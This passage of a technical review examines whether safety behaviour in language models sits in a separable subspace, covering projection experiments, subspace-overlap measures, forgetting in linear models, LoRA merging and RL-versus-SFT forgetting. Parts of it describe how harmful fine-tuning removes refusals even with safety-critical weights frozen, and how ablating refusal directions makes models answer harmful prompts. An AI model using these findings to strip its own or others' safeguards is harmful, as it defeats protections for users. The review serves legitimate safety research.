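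*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou et al., 2025) tested separation by comparing the input directions of safety updates with those of the original weights. The score for each weight matrix was the largest of the 64 dot products between the update's top eight directions and the original matrix's top eight. The highest-scoring matrices typically scored below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

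The capability scores fit this pattern. Full fine-tuning on refusals cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 54.5 to 9.3, while LoRA cut it only to 53.5. But Mou and colleagues note that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless instructions, so part of the drop comes from refusals.

The LoRA score is close to what chance would produce. With 64 random dot products for each of more than 200 matrices, the largest overall would be about 0.06 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. LoRA safety updates are therefore oriented almost at random relative to the eight strongest directions of the original weights. This doesn't show that safety avoids the directions capabilities use, because those eight directions can't represent all of a model's capabilities. LoRA updates for finance and code were less orthogonal to the original weights than the safety updates were,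 and they did more damage to general performance.

Separation may also vary between models. *DeepSight* (2026), which presents a toolkit for testing model safety, reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct represents safe and unsafe behaviour in clearly separable subspaces, while in InternLM3-8B the two subspaces overlap. Qwen also resisted attacks better, but it is nine times the size of InternLM, so the comparison can't show that separation was the reason.

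### Projecting later updates onto alignment directions

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether directions taken from safety training are specific to safety. They used Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen-2.5. For each, the alignment update is the weights of the developer's aligned model minus those of its base model. Developers also train aligned models to be helpful, so the researchers made separate safety updates by fine-tuning base models only on safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset.

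They then trained the aligned models further, on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. In *parallel projection*, they kept only the part of this later update that lay in the top k output directions of the alignment update, and added that part to the aligned model. One control used k randomly chosen directions of the alignment update, and another used directions from a random matrix.

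Neither the harmful update nor the mathematics update had more of its energy in the top directions than expected by chance. If those directions were specific to safety, the harmful update should have had more there than the mathematics update. The behaviour of the resulting models did depend on the directions, though. The table gives results for projection onto a quarter of the directions, with the random matrix as the control. The mathematics score is accuracy on GSM8K, and GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. The two "before and after" columns compare the aligned model with the fully fine-tuned one.

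| Model | Maths, before and after | Top 25% | Random 25% | Harmfulness, before and after | Top 25% | Random 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47, 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13, 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61, 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
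| Llama-2 7B | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the top quarter of the directions produced 43% of the full gain in mathematics and 46% of the full rise in harmfulness. A random quarter produced about 20% of each, although it kept the same share of the update's energy. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along the top directions has a large effect, whether the training is useful or harmful.

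An update can do much of its damage in the alignment directions even if it has no more energy there than expected by chance, so a low energy-kept ratio is not reassuring by itself. To check for such damage, a researcher has to run the projected model and compare its behaviour with that of a random control that keeps the same energy.

The table doesn't quite support the paper's claim that the top directions amplify useful and harmful behaviour equally. The top directions produced more harmfulness than random ones in all five models, by 0.15 to 0.43 points, but their advantage in mathematics is clear only in the two smallest models. In the other three, the mathematics difference is 0.01 either way, which is well within chance on a test of 1,319 problems.

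An experiment with mixed data found the opposite pattern. When 20% of the training examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems, the top quarter again gave the two smallest models more mathematical ability than a random quarter (0.53 against 0.50, and 0.20 against 0.16), but almost no extra harmfulness (1.65 against 1.64, and 2.90 in both cases). The top directions therefore favour harmful behaviour in some settings and useful behaviour in others, which is hard to reconcile with a subspace reserved for safety.

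The mixed data was mainly meant to test *orthogonal projection*, which removes the top alignment directions from an update and keeps the rest. If harmfulness lay in those directions, removing them should reduce it more than it reduces mathematical ability, but the two fell together. Removing the top directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. These results come from the paper's graphs because the caption on this experiment's table of scores describes parallel projection, and the scores rise with the number of directions, as they would if the directions were kept.

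Ponkshe and colleagues found that projecting single layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B didn't separate safety from learning at any of the ten layers they tested. They saw the same pattern in a Llama-3.2 1B model that they safety-tuned with DPO. In the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models, MMLU scores stayed within about one point across all projections, and the models refused at most 6% of harmless prompts, so neither a general loss of ability nor excessive refusal explains the results.

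A more serious problem is that the "alignment" update also improved the model's mathematical ability. The base version of Qwen-2.5 1.5B scored 0.21 on GSM8K and the aligned version scored 0.47, so the update's leading directions are unlikely to be specific to safety. The separate safety updates avoid this problem, but they made the models only slightly safer. Safety tuning lowered the harmfulness score of the Llama-2 7B base model from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the developer's aligned version scores 1.74. Results from these updates are therefore weak evidence about models with strong safety training.

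### Comparing subspaces directly

The projections test only the directions that alignment or safety training changed most. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a safety subspace elsewhere by comparing pairs of updates with Mode Subspace Overlap (MSO). They reasoned that if such a subspace existed, alignment and harmful fine-tuning should both act on it, in opposite directions, so their updates should overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics training.

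All the pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but alignment and harmful training never overlapped the most in any layer of any model. Mathematics and harmful training overlapped most in the main comparison, while mathematics and safety training overlapped most with the safety-tuned models.

The paper describes one of the updates in these comparisons as the alignment update with its sign reversed, which would push the model back towards its unaligned base. Overlap ignores sign, so the scores can't show whether an update undoes alignment or strengthens it.

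The ranking of the pairs may also have causes unrelated to safety. The mathematics and harmful updates start from the same aligned model and use the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, while the alignment update starts from the base model and covers the developer's whole post-training process. Similar training settings could raise the overlap between the first two regardless of their data. The chance baseline for MSO can also differ between pairs. A fairer ranking would use each pair's score relative to its own baseline, which the paper plots.

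Harmful fine-tuning might bypass the alignment directions. When Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights, fine-tuning still removed refusals, possibly by creating new pathways around those weights. If so, harmful fine-tuning would overlap little with the directions that refusals depend on, even in a model where those directions were distinct from capability directions.

The last experiment compared activations instead of weights. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful text, and recorded the activations at the last generated token. Activations from the two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics problems. The result held when they used early tokens, and when they replaced the mathematics problems with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals.

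But two sets of activations can span the same subspace and still be easy to separate. Suppose a layer represents harmful prompts as (a, 1) and harmless prompts as (a, −1), where a varies between 9 and 11. Both sets span the whole plane, so their overlap is 1, yet the sign of the second number separates them perfectly. Cao and colleagues' classifiers relied on this kind of difference, and could still separate harmful from harmless requests after fine-tuning. High MSO between activations therefore means the two kinds of prompt use the same directions, but it doesn't rule out a single direction along which they differ.

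### Competing definitions of a safety subspace

Some of the disagreement comes from papers using the same name for different objects. Further definitions appear in *SafeAnchor* (2026), *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) and *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025).

| Source | What defines the safety subspace | What its directions represent |
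|---|---|---|
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Top singular vectors of an alignment or safety update | Where training changed the weights most |
| Wei and colleagues | Top output directions for refusals, minus those for ordinary instructions | What only refusals need |
| Zhou and colleagues | Top output directions for refusals, with no subtraction | What refusals need |
| *Safety at One Shot* | Top singular vectors of the gradient on refusals | Where further safety training would move the weights |
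| *SafeAnchor* | Top eigenvectors of the Fisher information of LoRA weights on safety data | Which changes most affect the model's outputs on that data |
| *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* | The weight vectors most aligned with a classifier's direction for safe and unsafe answers | Which weights write along that direction |
| *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* | The directions spanned by safety-related features of a sparse autoencoder | Which learned features relate to safety |

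These subspaces need not coincide. Refusals may depend heavily on a direction that pre-training created and safety training never changed. That direction would be prominent in Wei and colleagues' method but absent from the alignment update. Sun and colleagues do not need to define a safety subspace, because their method estimates a capability subspace from gradients and keeps safety training out of it.

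The sparse autoencoder in the last row is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of many more features than the layer has dimensions, with only a few active at once. The paper argues that each dimension of the raw activations mix several features, and that safety becomes separable only after this step. If that is right, a search through raw activations could miss real structure. Ponkshe and colleagues also list their restriction to linear subspaces as a limitation.

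Even a single definition can give different answers on different data. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) applied four methods for finding safety regions to ten safety datasets. For each method, they took the components that appeared in at least one of the ten regions and calculated the fraction that appeared in all ten. A method that finds the same region every time would score 1.

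The SNIP score gave results of 0.28 to 0.46, depending on the model and the cut-offs. Wanda, another score from Wei and colleagues' paper, which multiplies a weight's size by the size of its inputs, gave 0.55 to 0.72. A method that selects whole rows or columns of weight matrices gave 0.48 to 0.62. A method based on LoRA weights gave about 0.4 in two models and 0.01 in a third. Li and colleagues couldn't get the last method, which selects whole layers, to identify a unique set.

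They read these scores as low to moderate agreement, but a ten-way score is a strict test. If all ten regions are the same size and the score is 0.29, a shared core could make up as much as 80% of each region, with the other 20% unique to that region. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have essentially no weights in common. The SNIP results are therefore compatible with a large stable core.

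More damagingly, when they subtracted the utility region, as Wei and colleagues had done, the scores fell to between 0.15 and 0.26 for SNIP and between 0.14 and 0.19 for the row-and-column method. So the parts of the safety regions that stay the same across datasets are disproportionately those shared with utility, and the parts that look specific to safety depend more on the data. For SNIP and Wanda, these remaining parts also matched better when the datasets covered similar kinds of harm, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. Some of what these methods isolate may therefore be specific to particular harms, such as drugs or cybercrime, and not to refusing in general.

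### Which results can both be true

Results from Wei et al. and Ponkshe et al., which are often cited on opposite sides of this question, both suggest that the strongest directions associated with safety serve many purposes. When Wei et al. removed the top safety direction, the model lost its general ability. In Ponkshe et al.'s experiments, the top alignment directions strengthened both mathematical ability and harmfulness.

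The case for separation depends on the directions that remain after removing those important for utility, and Ponkshe and colleagues didn't test these remaining directions. They derived all their candidate weight subspaces from updates, without removing any capability directions. A small set of directions could therefore be necessary for refusals and mostly unnecessary for other tasks, even though neither the alignment update nor the harmful update is concentrated there.

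Ponkshe and colleagues also accept that researchers can find directions in a particular model's activations that switch refusals on or off. But they object to treating such directions as a stable safety subspace that developers can edit or protect without affecting anything else. Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment supports this objection, because fine-tuning could remove refusals without changing the weights that refusals had depended on.

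Zhou and colleagues' claim that the safety subspace is both stable during fine-tuning and isolated from general capabilities does conflict with this evidence. Their method restored refusals with little loss of performance on narrow tasks, but a successful repair doesn't require either property. Adding a strong push towards refusal could work even if fine-tuning had changed the original mechanism, and a news classifier could keep its accuracy even if the push damaged abilities it doesn't use.

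## Does less overlap mean less interference?

Researchers looking for a separate safety subspace assume that two kinds of training interfere less with each other when they use different directions. In a simple linear model, this is true only for some pairs of tasks, depending on whether the tasks require compatible outputs. The experimental results are also mixed. Nearly all come from ordinary fine-tuning or merging fine-tuned models, so they are only indirect evidence about value training.

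### Two tasks in a linear model

Evron and colleagues bound forgetting in a linear model by cos²θ sin²θ, which can be derived in a few steps. The model's output for an input x is the dot product w·x, where w is a vector of weights that start at zero. On each task, gradient descent moves w to the nearest weights that give zero error on that task.

Suppose each task is a single example. The first has input a and correct output y₁, and the second has input b and correct output y₂. Both inputs have length one, and the angle between them is θ.

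1. Training on the first task moves the weights from zero to y₁a. The output for a is now y₁(a·a) = y₁, which is correct.
2. These weights give y₁cos θ for b, so the error on the second task is y₂ − y₁cos θ. Training removes it by adding (y₂ − y₁cos θ)b to the weights.
3. The added weights change the output for a by (y₂ − y₁cos θ)cos θ, because b·a = cos θ. That output was correct before, so the whole change is error.

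Squaring the error gives the forgetting:

loss on the first task = cos²θ (y₂ − y₁cos θ)²

The factor cos²θ is the subspace overlap of the two lines, and it determines how much of the second task's correction spills over to the first. The other factor is the squared size of the correction, which also depends on the angle.

Evron and colleagues assume that one vector of weights, w*, solves both tasks, so that y₁ = a·w* and y₂ = b·w*. The size of the correction is then (b − a cos θ)·w*. The vector b − a cos θ is the part of b at right angles to a, and its length is sin θ. If e is the unit vector in that direction,

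loss on the first task = cos²θ sin²θ (e·w*)²

For a given w*, forgetting is therefore proportional to cos²θ sin²θ. At 0° the two inputs are the same, so a model that has solved the first task has nothing to correct on the second. At 90° the correction is large but doesn't affect the first task. Forgetting peaks at 45°, where the correction is still substantial and much of it affects the first task.

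Evron and colleagues prove a matching result for tasks with many examples. A model that learns two tasks with a shared solution is guaranteed not to forget, whatever the correct outputs are, only if every principal angle between the tasks' inputs is 0° or 90°.

The result changes if the tasks require opposite outputs. With y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −1, the loss on the first task is cos²θ (1 + cos θ)², which rises steadily with overlap.

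| Angle | Overlap | Shared solution, worst case | Opposite outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.19 | 2.61 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.46 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At full overlap, the model ends up giving −1 for an input whose correct output was 1, a squared error of 4. An untrained model would give 0, a squared error of 1.

The last two columns differ because Evron and colleagues also assume that w* has length at most one. Since y₁ − y₂ = (a − b)·w*, the correct outputs for two inputs can't differ by more than the distance between the inputs. The last column violates this limit.

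Value training can be of either kind. A model trained to answer politely should still give much the same content it learned to give in capability training, whereas a model trained to refuse questions about dangerous chemistry must refuse inputs that closely resemble ones it learned to answer. The same high overlap could be harmless in the first case and very damaging in the second.

### Repeated training and long sequences

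Developers may also return to earlier data, and this changes which angle is worst. After n passes through both tasks, Evron and colleagues' bound on the loss for the first task becomes

(cos²θ)²ⁿ⁻¹ sin²θ

The worst angle falls from 45° after one pass to 30° after two and about 13° after ten, and the bound at that angle falls from 0.25 to 0.11 and then 0.02. At small angles each correction is small, so the model approaches the shared solution slowly. If a developer alternates between safety data and capability data, the model may forget little at first on pairs with high overlap but take the longest to reach their shared solution.

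A long sequence of similar tasks can make a model forget the first one even if no single step does much harm. Suppose eleven tasks share a solution, and each task's input is at 9° to the previous one, so that the first and last are at right angles. After training on the first task, training on the second can raise the loss on the first to at most 0.024, and training directly on the last would leave it at zero. But training on all eleven in order can raise it to 0.78. Evron and colleagues prove that in longer sequences even the average loss over all the tasks can get close to 1. Measuring overlap only between neighbouring rounds of training, or only between the first and last, would miss this forgetting.

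Evidence from neural networks partly agrees with the linear model. Evron and colleagues cite experiments by Vinay Ramasesh and others in which forgetting was small when tasks were either very similar or very different. They also cite Sebastian Lee and others, who found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity in a two-layer network, though they defined similarity differently. Thang Doan and others had concluded that more similar tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues attribute that conclusion to an upper bound looser than their own.

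### A fitted law for LoRA

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposed a formula for forgetting when a model learns one task after another with LoRA. The tasks were ordinary classification, with no value training. The formula uses the smallest principal angle, θ, between the subspaces that the two tasks' gradients span:

forgetting = α(1 − cos²θ) + β

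On synthetic tasks with chosen angles, 1 − cos²θ had a correlation of 0.994 with forgetting, with a best fit of α = 1.93 and β = −0.07. Because α is positive, forgetting rises as the tasks become more separate and is highest when they are orthogonal.

The first-order argument predicts that less overlap means less interference. The old task's gradient g lies in its own gradient subspace, so an update d changes the old task's loss by g·d to first order, which is at most ‖g‖‖d‖cos θ. This bound falls to zero at 90°. Steele's proof starts from the bound and adds a curvature term that doesn't depend on the angle. It then replaces cos θ with 1 − cos²θ, which rises with the angle, without deriving the change. Steele acknowledges that the formula is an empirical fit and that the data determined its sign.

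The near-perfect correlation in the synthetic result is hard to interpret because Steele describes how the gradient matrices were generated but not how forgetting was computed from them. The correlation could reflect something about learning or only the way the tasks were built.

The evidence from real data comes mainly from CIFAR-100, a set of small images that Steele split into ten tasks of ten classes each. Across pairs of tasks, the correlation between angle and forgetting was −0.507, so more separate tasks were forgotten less. But when Steele analysed the layers separately, the correlation between 1 − cos²θ and forgetting was 0.525, and it was positive in six of the seven layers.

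Steele attributes the conflict to task difficulty, arguing that tasks with a small angle between them have similar representations in the pre-trained model, which makes them easier and so reduces forgetting. This could explain why the fitted α is positive, but it doesn't explain the pairwise result, as it was meant to. If smaller angles went with less forgetting, the correlation between angle and forgetting would be positive, but it was negative. Steele cites a correlation of −0.42 for task difficulty as support, but doesn't say what difficulty was correlated with.

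The simplest reading is that the data are too limited to determine the sign of the relationship between angle and forgetting. They cover only eight to ten task pairs, with angles from 45° to 71°. Steele notes that with eight pairs, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.9. Within that range of angles, both columns of the linear model predict less forgetting at wider angles, which agrees with the pairwise correlation. Tasks that were nearly aligned or nearly orthogonal would have been more informative.

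Steele also tested O-LoRA, a method that pushes each new LoRA update to be orthogonal to the earlier ones. Forgetting was 12.9% with O-LoRA and 13.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.73). Steele concludes that orthogonal methods add little when tasks are already well separated. But O-LoRA widened the average angle only from 1.05 to 1.06 radians, or about half a degree, so this experiment can't show how a substantial increase in separation would affect forgetting. If the fitted law were right, such an increase would make forgetting worse.

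Another claim is that the rank of the LoRA updates affects forgetting only when tasks are similar. The correlation between rank and forgetting was 0.68 at small angles and 0.12 at large ones. The gradients of rank-16 updates were concentrated in little more than one direction, which would explain why additional rank made little difference. But forgetting on CIFAR-100 was 8.6% at rank 4, 13.5% at rank 8 and 12.7% at rank 16, so rank may have had some effect at the angles in these experiments.

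### Which measures predict successful merging?

Merging separately fine-tuned copies of a model is a useful test of interference because neither copy's update could adapt to the other during training. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, ran the largest comparison of measures in this setting. They fine-tuned two image models, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, on 20 classification tasks, which gave 190 pairs of fine-tuned copies for each model.

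Zhou and colleagues merged every pair using five methods. Weight averaging and task arithmetic add scaled copies of the two updates. TIES first drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts, while DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest. TSV makes overlapping singular directions orthogonal before adding the updates. To score a merged model, they divided its accuracy on each task by the accuracy of the model fine-tuned for that task, then averaged the two ratios.

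For each pair they also computed 28 measures before merging:

- five compare the whole updates, for example by cosine or distance
- seven estimate how many directions the updates occupy
- six measure the overlap of singular directions or the similarity of singular values
- four compare activations
- six compare gradients, computed from ten examples per task

They then fitted a weighted sum of the measures to predict the merging score, with a penalty that pushed unhelpful coefficients towards zero. To test it, they held out the 19 pairs involving each task in turn and fitted the coefficients on the other 171. The table lists the average correlation between predicted and actual scores on the held-out pairs. Its last column gives the correlation of one measure by itself, the overlap of the top ten input directions, over all 190 pairs.

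| Merging method | All measures, ViT-B/16 | All measures, ViT-B/32 | Top input overlap alone, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.445 | 0.619 | 0.062 |
| Weight averaging | 0.589 | 0.699 | −0.051 |
| TSV | 0.627 | 0.692 | −0.068 |
| TIES | 0.463 | 0.543 | 0.064 |
| DARE | 0.596 | 0.684 | −0.047 |

The combined measures therefore explain roughly a fifth to a half of the variation in merging success, including for tasks not used in the fitting. They can help choose which pairs to try first, but they are too weak to replace testing the merged model.

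In the combined formula, greater overlap of the top input directions was associated with *better* merging, with a positive coefficient for all five methods and both models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that two updates are less likely to conflict when they change the same main input directions. This would fit the linear model at small angles if the tasks share a solution, as two image-classification tasks might.

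The positive coefficient is weaker evidence than it looks. On its own, the same overlap barely correlated with merging success, and the sign of the correlation varied between methods. Overlap of the top *output* directions did little better, with correlations from −0.05 to 0.10. The positive sign appears only when the formula also includes many other measures, some of them closely related. For TSV on ViT-B/16, for example, the coefficient is +0.014 for overlap of the top input directions and −0.015 for overlap of the bottom ones. Raising both overlaps by the same amount barely changes the prediction, so the prediction depends on the difference between them.

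Overlap of the weakest input directions was a better predictor for some merging methods. The updates hardly respond to these directions, so the overlap may partly reflect inputs that neither task needed. The correlation was about 0.28 for TIES and 0.21 for task arithmetic, but close to zero or slightly negative for the other three methods. A result about overlap from one merging method may therefore not apply to another, let alone to training one task after another.

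To find out which kinds of measure mattered most, Zhou and colleagues removed each group in turn and fitted the formula again.

| Measures removed | Change in correlation, ViT-B/16 | Change in correlation, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | −0.149 | −0.131 |
| Subspace overlap | −0.045 | −0.014 |
| Whole updates | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Activations | +0.002 | −0.059 |
| Number of directions | +0.020 | +0.012 |

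The gradient measures were clearly the most useful. Removing the subspace measures hurt predictions much less on average, although it lowered the correlation by 0.170 for TIES on ViT-B/16. Measures of how many directions the updates occupy made predictions slightly worse.

Most of the signal in Zhou and colleagues' gradient result came from the distance between the two models' gradients, although they describe the result as a matter of alignment. Distance had the largest consistent coefficient (−0.0235 on average), while the coefficient for the gradients' cosine similarity was only +0.0020. By itself, gradient cosine never correlated above 0.09 with merging success. Distance depends on the size of the gradients as well as their direction, so a model with unusually large gradients will be far from most others whatever the angle. This reading fits Zhou and colleagues' follow-up, in which fine-tuning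 models with a penalty on gradient size improved merging scores by about 0.4 percentage points on average.

On their own, the cosine and dot product of the whole updates also predicted almost nothing, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.08. This is a reason for caution about the first-order argument for using the dot product. One possible explanation is that the cosines between updates for unrelated tasks are all close to zero and so vary little. Another is that fine-tuning moves the models far enough for curvature to matter. All these results come from image classifiers, and the 190 pairs are made from only 20 tasks, so they are not independent tests.

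### Forcing LoRA updates to be orthogonal

A more direct test is to change the overlap deliberately and check whether interference changes too. Researchers have mostly done this with LoRA adapters, which are LoRA updates stored separately so that users can add several to one model.

Some results support making adapters orthogonal. *LoRI* (2025) freezes the adapters' input-side matrices at random values, which makes the adapters nearly orthogonal, and argues that they can then be merged with little interference. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that average accuracy after merging dropped significantly when the adapters were made less orthogonal, and calls orthogonality a decisive factor. That result is evidence that adding overlap can do harm, but it doesn't show that removing the little that remains would help.

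Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025), in *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, trained adapters for mathematics, medicine and finance on GPT-2 Small, a very small language model. They added the adapters in pairs and compared the perplexity of each sum, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, with that of a single adapter trained on both datasets. The three pairs had typical cosines of 0.051, 0.058 and 0.071. Their perplexity was 9% lower, 5% higher and 28% higher, respectively, than with joint training.

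Higher cosines went with worse results, but three pairs made from three datasets can't separate the effect of the cosine from that of the datasets. The pattern also did not hold when Cao and colleagues combined a two-domain adapter with a third domain. Cosines of 0.071, 0.082 and 0.087 then went with increases of 87%, 52% and 104%.

The clearest evidence against the idea that less overlap means less interference comes from image generation. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained 30 adapters, each for one visual concept such as a particular object. When they combined two adapters, they randomly assigned each position in a layer's output to one of them, then doubled the values each adapter kept to compensate for those it lost. The two contributions never share a position, so they are exactly orthogonal for every input.

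This method discards half of each adapter's output, which could harm the images whether or not the outputs are orthogonal. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a control that also discarded half of each output at random, but let the remaining halves overlap. They generated 1,740 images with each method, and five people judged which image in a pair better represented both concepts.

| Comparison | Share of cases won by the first method |
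|---|---|
| Plain addition against orthogonal merging | 81.3% |
| Plain addition against random dropping | 84.0% |
| Orthogonal merging against random dropping | 52.7% |

Plain addition won easily, but mainly because dropping outputs lowered image quality. The last row isolates the effect of orthogonality, and the advantage there was less than three percentage points above an even split. The images from all three methods were also very similar in meaning, according to an automatic measure. So making the contributions strictly orthogonal barely helped the model combine two concepts. The result might differ for adapters that overlap strongly to begin with, because there would be more interference to remove.

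Nearly orthogonal adapters can still contain related information. Pulici and colleagues trained adapters on single articles, and all of them were close to orthogonal, yet the small differences in distance between them reflected the articles' subjects. On average, 71% of an adapter's six nearest neighbours came from the same subject area, compared with 16% expected by chance.

### Orthogonal directions in a nonlinear network

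Orthogonal changes to activations can interact when later layers combine them, just as orthogonal weight updates can interact through the curvature of the loss. Suppose one update raises only neuron x₁ from 0 to 1 and another raises only neuron x₂ from 0 to 1, so the two changes are orthogonal. If a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), either update alone leaves it at 0, but together they raise it to 0.5.

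In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found such interactions between directions that control refusals. Their first direction, v, is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They used gradient descent to find a second direction, r, at right angles to v. Adding either direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing either makes it answer harmful ones.

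Within a single layer, removing v from an activation vector x can't change how far x extends along r:

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x, because r·v = 0

Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two directions, r or v, throughout the model and measured the cosine between the activations and the other direction at each layer, on 128 harmful prompts. Removing either direction lowered the cosine with the other in the later layers. This drop must come from what the later layers compute, because the projection itself would raise the cosine by shortening the activation vector without changing its component along the other direction.

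They therefore proposed a stricter standard than orthogonality. Two directions are *representationally independent* if removing either one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other direction in any layer. Because the test intervenes on the activations, it includes the effects of all the nonlinear steps between the removal and the measurement. The result applies only to the prompts tested, so two directions that are independent on harmful requests might interact on others.

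By penalizing violations of this standard, Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that barely affected one another. In Gemma 2 2B, attacks succeeded steadily more often as the researchers removed more of these directions together, and removing four or more led to more successful attacks than removing only v. Directions chosen this way therefore seem to control partly separate mechanisms.

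These experiments compared refusal directions only with each other. The same test could be applied to a refusal direction and a capability direction, such as one for mathematics or coding, by removing one and checking whether the other weakens in later layers. Some of Wollschläger and colleagues' other results suggest that side effects on capabilities depend on more than the choice of concept. Removing v from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. When they instead searched for a refusal direction while penalising changes in the model's outputs on harmless prompts, removing it lowered the score only to 56.7. Across seven models, this method reduced the drop in TruthfulQA score by about 40% on average. The penalty was a KL divergence between outputs, so the search limited the damage without measuring any angle to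 a capability subspace.

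## Which measures predict capability loss?

In the broadest comparison of measures that might predict capability loss, KL divergence performed best, but the comparison used a toy network. Other studies link forgetting to changes in the singular vectors of a model's weights. Almost all this evidence comes from training on tasks such as mathematics, science, code and card games, so its relevance to value training is uncertain.

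### Nine predictors on a toy task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked in *RL's Razor* why reinforcement learning (RL) damages earlier abilities less than SFT does. In RL, a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, whereas in SFT it learns to imitate answers it is given. Comparing predictors of forgetting takes hundreds of training runs, so they built a task small enough to make that many runs practical.

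Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. For the digits, any answer of the right parity counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

Because each picture has several correct answers, two networks can be equally accurate and still differ greatly from the original. Suppose the original gives each even label a probability of 0.2 for the picture of a 4. A network that keeps these probabilities is always right and has a KL divergence of 0. A network that gives 0.96 to label 0 and 0.01 to each of the other four is also always right, but its KL divergence from the original is

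0.2 ln(0.2/0.96) + 4 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01) ≈ 2.08

This is forward KL, which weights each label by the original model's probability. Reverse KL swaps the two models and gives 1.39 here.

The researchers trained networks with RL and with SFT on different sets of correct labels, at 15 learning rates, which gave about 500 networks per method, counting intermediate checkpoints. They then modeled forgetting as a quadratic function of each candidate predictor and reported R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

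| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute change in output probabilities) | 0.80 |
| Change in output probabilities, L2 (root of summed squares) | 0.56 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (largest singular value) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L2, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |
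| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |

Forward KL was clearly the best predictor of forgetting, and the same curve fitted both RL and SFT. For activation change, the two methods followed different curves, so the same amount of change corresponded to different amounts of forgetting.

The table doesn't include any principal angle, subspace overlap or energy-kept ratio, so it can't show whether those measures would have done better. Shenfeld and colleagues also examined the rank and sparsity of the updates, which earlier work had proposed as predictors of forgetting, but they give no R² for either. Every method produced full-rank updates. Some RL updates looked sparse, with many weights unchanged, but this was a rounding effect that disappeared when the researchers trained with 32-bit numbers.

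Fisher-weighted change scores surprisingly low. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher information F on the old task, where ½ dᵀFd approximates the KL divergence that an update d causes. This divergence should be more relevant to forgetting than any measurement on the new task. Perhaps the updates were too large for the approximation to hold.

The toy network may also make new-task KL look like a better predictor of capability loss than it is. Digits and clothing share the same ten outputs, so training that moves all the probability to labels 0 and 1 could push clothing images towards those labels too. A language model's outputs on new and old tasks may be less closely linked.

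Two further experiments suggest that the choice of labels causes the forgetting. In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to the original in KL divergence, then used them for SFT. These networks forgot less than those trained with RL. In the second, SFT used labels from an RL-trained network and matched RL on both tasks.

### Why RL stays close to the original model

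Suppose a model gives probability 0.3 to a correct answer A, 0.1 to a correct answer B and 0.6 to wrong answers. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.25. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this new distribution has the lowest reverse KL from the original of any distribution that is always correct. Its reverse KL is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92, whereas always answering A would give ln(1/0.3), or 1.20.

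They show that RL with a right-or-wrong reward repeatedly moves the model towards such a rescaled version of itself. Under further assumptions, training ends at the correct solution closest to the starting model. SFT lacks this tendency because the answers it imitates can be arbitrarily far from what the model would have written.

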